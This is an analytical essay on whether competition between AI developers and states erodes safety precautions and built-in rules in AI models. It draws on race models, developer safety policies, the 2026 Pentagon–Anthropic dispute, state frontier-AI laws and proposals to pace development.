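Developers who prefer a careful race might promise each other to take precautions. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds such promises to the earlier model. Two teams can agree before a race to play safely. If either refuses, a team that wanted the agreement plays carelessly too.

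With the payoffs given above, a team that refuses an agreement now meets another careless team and gets 0.3, instead of beating a slow, careful rival for 0.6. Two teams that keep an agreement get 0.5 each, less the cost of making it. A team could still promise to be careful and then cheat, so the model includes a sanction that slows cheats down. In one setting, the sanction cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and imposing it cuts the honest team's speed from 1 to 0.7, so the honest team wins. An outside institution could also impose the sanction without slowing the honest team.

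Han and colleagues found that these agreements reduced careless play where it did harm. Unlike a penalty on all careless play, they also left teams that had made no promise free to take risks where the extra speed was worth it.

Another approach is to make victory less valuable. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a promise by AI developers to give much of any extremely large profits to good causes. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to the Armstrong model, with every team promising to donate part of the prize if it wins. In the earlier example of teams with capabilities 1.0 and 0.8, where each regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster, promising half the prize would raise the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4, and promising 80% would raise it to 1. This assumes that the teams value the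 donations as much as their own winnings. Bova and colleagues found that firms had most reason to join when the competition was most dangerous.

These models are the best theoretical answer to the second premise, because they show competitors choosing to restrain themselves. But the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed it, and the winner might be powerful enough to break its promise. In Han's model, a rival that refuses under any circumstances brings back the careless race, and a sanction works only if somebody can slow down a competitor that cheats. So Vinge's objection to bans, that someone outside the agreement will go ahead, still has force. It is strongest when the rival is a state that won't allow inspections, or one whose machine is already too capable for anyone to restrain.

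### Who has quoted or restated the argument

Few writers seem to quote Vinge's sentence about rules, and those who quote the 1993 paper tend to choose its forecast. An essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, for example, predicts that the likely makers of AI will not adopt anything like Asimov's Laws, and then quotes the thirty-year forecast. The novelist Robert Sawyer has argued that AI development is a business and that businesses have little interest in fundamental safeguards. He reaches Vinge's conclusion without the first premise, since a business might leave out a rule even if the rule did not reduce the machine's ability.

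The formal work on races draws on other sources. Armstrong and colleagues cite I. J. Good and the philosopher David Chalmers for the idea that the first true AIs would be extremely powerful, but they don't cite Vinge. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) restates the argument that rival teams will divert resources from safety, and credits it to Bostrom's 2014 book and to Armstrong and colleagues. This argument concerns the precautions developers take, which may or may not include rules inside the finished machine. Hendrycks's passage on side-constraints comes closest to restating Vinge's claim, because it compares machines with different rules and explains why the less restricted ones would win.

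In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea of the Singularity. One commentator warned that a machine told to "serve humans" might decide that "humans" can mean robots. In his replies, Vinge discussed other forms of competition, including the arms race between two states that he described again in 2003, but he did not mention built-in rules.

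## What AI developers, customers and governments have done under competition

Vinge's second premise is that competition favours the more able machine even when it is more dangerous. If so, developers will give up precautions when a rival may win without them, and customers will leave a supplier whose machine is too restricted. Both happened in 2025 and 2026, although the cases are less clear than they first appear, and some events in those years went against the premise.

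### Safety policies that depend on rivals

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI made its safeguards partly conditional on its rivals' behaviour. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the line about rivals drew criticism.

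The clause allows a developer to loosen its safeguards but does not itself loosen them, and its last condition sets a minimum. If every developer promised to stay more protective than the others, none could be the first to drop its safeguards. Only a company that had made no such promise could start the loosening, but it could then lower the minimum for everyone else.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it narrowed a promise it had made in 2023 not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Under the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it commits to delaying a highly capable model in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a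 significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, is already that careful, it will wait until it matches them.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is also the situation where the race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts that a leader will give up most of its precautions. Anthropic's reason was that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

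This is strong evidence of competitive pressure, because the company named its competitors as the reason in the document that made the change. But the change was smaller than it sounds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard. The person who led the rewrite points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

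Competition was only one of the reasons for Anthropic's new policy. In announcing it, Anthropic (2026) also wrote that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest measures might be impossible for any company acting alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

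The same announcement contains some evidence against Vinge's claim, because rivals copied Anthropic's precautions instead of exploiting them. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added classifiers against bioweapons requests that resembled Anthropic's. Anthropic had introduced its own in May 2025 at what it called "reasonable costs", and it warned that stricter safeguards might cost far more. This pattern fits a narrower form of Vinge's claim, in which competition discourages only expensive precautions.

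### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. (The new safety policy took effect on the day of the ultimatum, but this was probably a coincidence, since the person who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year.)

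On 27 February, President Trump and Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. In March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

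A supplier insisted on restrictions, the customer left, and a rival got the contract the same day. This looks much like what Vinge predicted, but the dispute began over limits on what the customer could do. Those limits differ from built-in rules because a contract can forbid uses that the AI itself would carry out.

Rules built into Claude later became part of the dispute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that upheld the designation, wrote that restrictions encoded in Claude had stopped it "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. Anthropic has, for example, blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and trains it on a written set of principles. The majority took seriously Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military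 operations. A customer with this fear would see a model with built-in rules as less reliable and a less restricted one as the safer purchase.

### What OpenAI agreed to

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claimed the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But its contract allows "all lawful purposes" and prevents the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

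OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards than on the contract. Its models would run only in the cloud, which it said ruled out fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the device itself. OpenAI would also run and update its own classifiers, involve its own cleared staff, and supply only models with safety training. It said other companies had reduced such safeguards in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. On that basis, it claimed its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. Axios reports the opposing view, that the agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

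If OpenAI's account is right, the supplier the Pentagon dropped relied on its contract, while the new one relied more on restrictions in and around the model. The Pentagon would then have chosen the company that accepted its wording on lawful use, and the choice would be no evidence that customers prefer models with fewer built-in rules. If the critics are right, the deal supports Vinge's premise better. Outsiders can't easily check which account is right, because the models run on classified networks.

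OpenAI asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company, and told officials that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

### Why the government acted

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which gave different explanations of the government's motive. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim" because its entire rationale was in a single four-page memorandum. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after designating it, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

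On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for its views. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The law in the second case defines supply-chain risk more broadly, and the majority read it as requiring no bad motive, according to CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

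Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning applies to OpenAI, which has kept "full discretion" over its safeguards. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

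If Judge Lin is right, Anthropic lost business because the government punished its speech, and the case is poor evidence of how customers choose AI. If the majority in Washington is right, a customer rejected a product because of its restrictions. In either case, the government did more than a buyer who preferred another product would need to do, because it also tried to stop defence contractors from using Claude. The *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* points out that Hegseth's order would have barred a company from defence contracting if it used Claude for its customer service chatbot.

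### The withdrawal of June 2026

A few months later, a different part of the same government acted against Anthropic because its models were too capable. Anthropic released Fable 5, the version of its newest model with extra safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from accessing it. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut off access for everyone, as Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* describes. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and that both returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6.

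For 19 days, a government kept highly capable AI models off the market while developers were competing. Competitors whose models stayed on sale presumably gained some customers, but the interruption was probably too short to change who led. It also did not favour restricted models over unfettered ones, since Fable 5 was taken off the market despite its safeguards.

Schneier on Security argues that such a ban can only delay the problem. It assumes that other leading models are no more than a few months behind and that freely available ones are less than a year behind. A company in Prague had already reproduced some of Anthropic's cybersecurity results with a smaller, cheaper model and better software around it. The argument is close to Vinge's view that forbidding an advance lets someone else get it first. But the essay also says a delay could be useful if people used it to agree on what to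 do, which Vinge doesn't mention in his remark about bans.

### Laws that bind every large developer

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models while competition continued. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the first two laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the third.

| State | In force | Main duties for large developers |
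|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

When a law applies to all the main competitors, companies have much less reason to drop a precaution, because complying doesn't put them behind. Companies seem to have adapted to these laws without much difficulty. OpenAI, for instance, has published a document explaining how its practices meet the California law and the European Union's code of practice.

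The state laws require paperwork, reports and audits, none of which makes a model less capable. New York's law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. These laws show that some regulation can pass despite competition, but they don't show what would happen to a law requiring built-in rules that make models less capable. No state law can bind a foreign government's own project.

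### Customers who might prefer restraint

Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company defied the Pentagon, according to Axios. Some people evidently liked Anthropic better for keeping its restrictions. However, the dispute had also brought it a lot of publicity, and downloading an app is a much smaller commitment than paying for one.

Anthropic has announced an alliance with the accounting firm KPMG that makes Claude available to more than 276,000 employees. Careful developers can therefore win large contracts, which would be surprising if every restriction put customers off. But KPMG may have chosen Claude for its ability and merely accepted the restrictions. Showing that customers pay for restraint would require comparing two products that are similar except for their restrictions, and none of these cases allows that comparison.

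Many businesses would no doubt pay for a reliable machine, but customers' demand for reliability can favor built-in rules or work against them. A bank may want rules that keep the machine from breaking the law on its behalf, while an army may not want any rule that could make the machine refuse an order.

### Competition and other causes

Nobody can observe the same companies in the same years without competition, so none of these cases proves that competition caused what happened. A monopolist might also drop expensive precautions to save money. A government with no military rivals might still object to a supplier that could refuse its requests. Anthropic might have given up its promise to pause even without rivals, since it thought no single company could carry out some of the measures.

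Companies' explanations of their own decisions are useful but not neutral, since a developer that wants to drop a commitment has a reason to blame its rivals. The public record is also selective, because the press reports broken promises and lawsuits but usually not the precautions that companies quietly keep or abandon.

### Whether dropping rules brings security

Governments often defend weaker rules by pointing to foreign rivals. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it does not even make a country safer. Its supporters assume that faster development produces a lasting lead, but Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. They also assume that regulation slows innovation, although clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and investors.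 Finally, they expect the leading country to be more secure, but weaker oversight also spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control.

The first point is the most persuasive, because a country gains little by permanently giving up a safeguard for a lead of a few months. But a race can be more dangerous when the rivals are close, as Armstrong and colleagues' model shows. The second point is weaker because Abiri draws partly on environmental rules for cars, and complying with rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine might cost much more than building a cleaner engine.

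Abiri argues mainly about what governments should do, while Vinge predicted what people would do, so both could be right. Countries might abandon their rules one after another and all end up less safe, like the careless teams in the race models. Abiri thinks deregulation persists because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories.

### Proposals to slow the race

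In 2026, many people at AI companies asked for outside limits on the competition. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

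In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for the leading developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

If rivals are only a few months behind, a company that waited 60 to 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. A law could remove that disadvantage by making all the leading American companies wait. Amodei's proposal therefore answers Vinge better than one company's promise would, and it delays an advance without forbidding it. Vinge would probably reply that a developer in another country could use the same 90 days to catch up. The employees' letter addresses this objection more directly because it calls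 for an international effort.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only when they can show adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate, but argued that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities suggests that these flaws are a serious problem for any such agreement.

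David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules for their own benefit, as Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large developers could pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than small ones. If Sacks is right about the motive, competition can sometimes lead companies to support restrictions because they would hurt rivals more. That would be an exception to Vinge's premise, though rules chosen for this reason might do little to make the machines safe.

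The companies kept racing while they made these proposals, as the race models would predict. As of early December 2026, neither Amodei's plan nor OpenAI's proposed limits had become binding on anyone.
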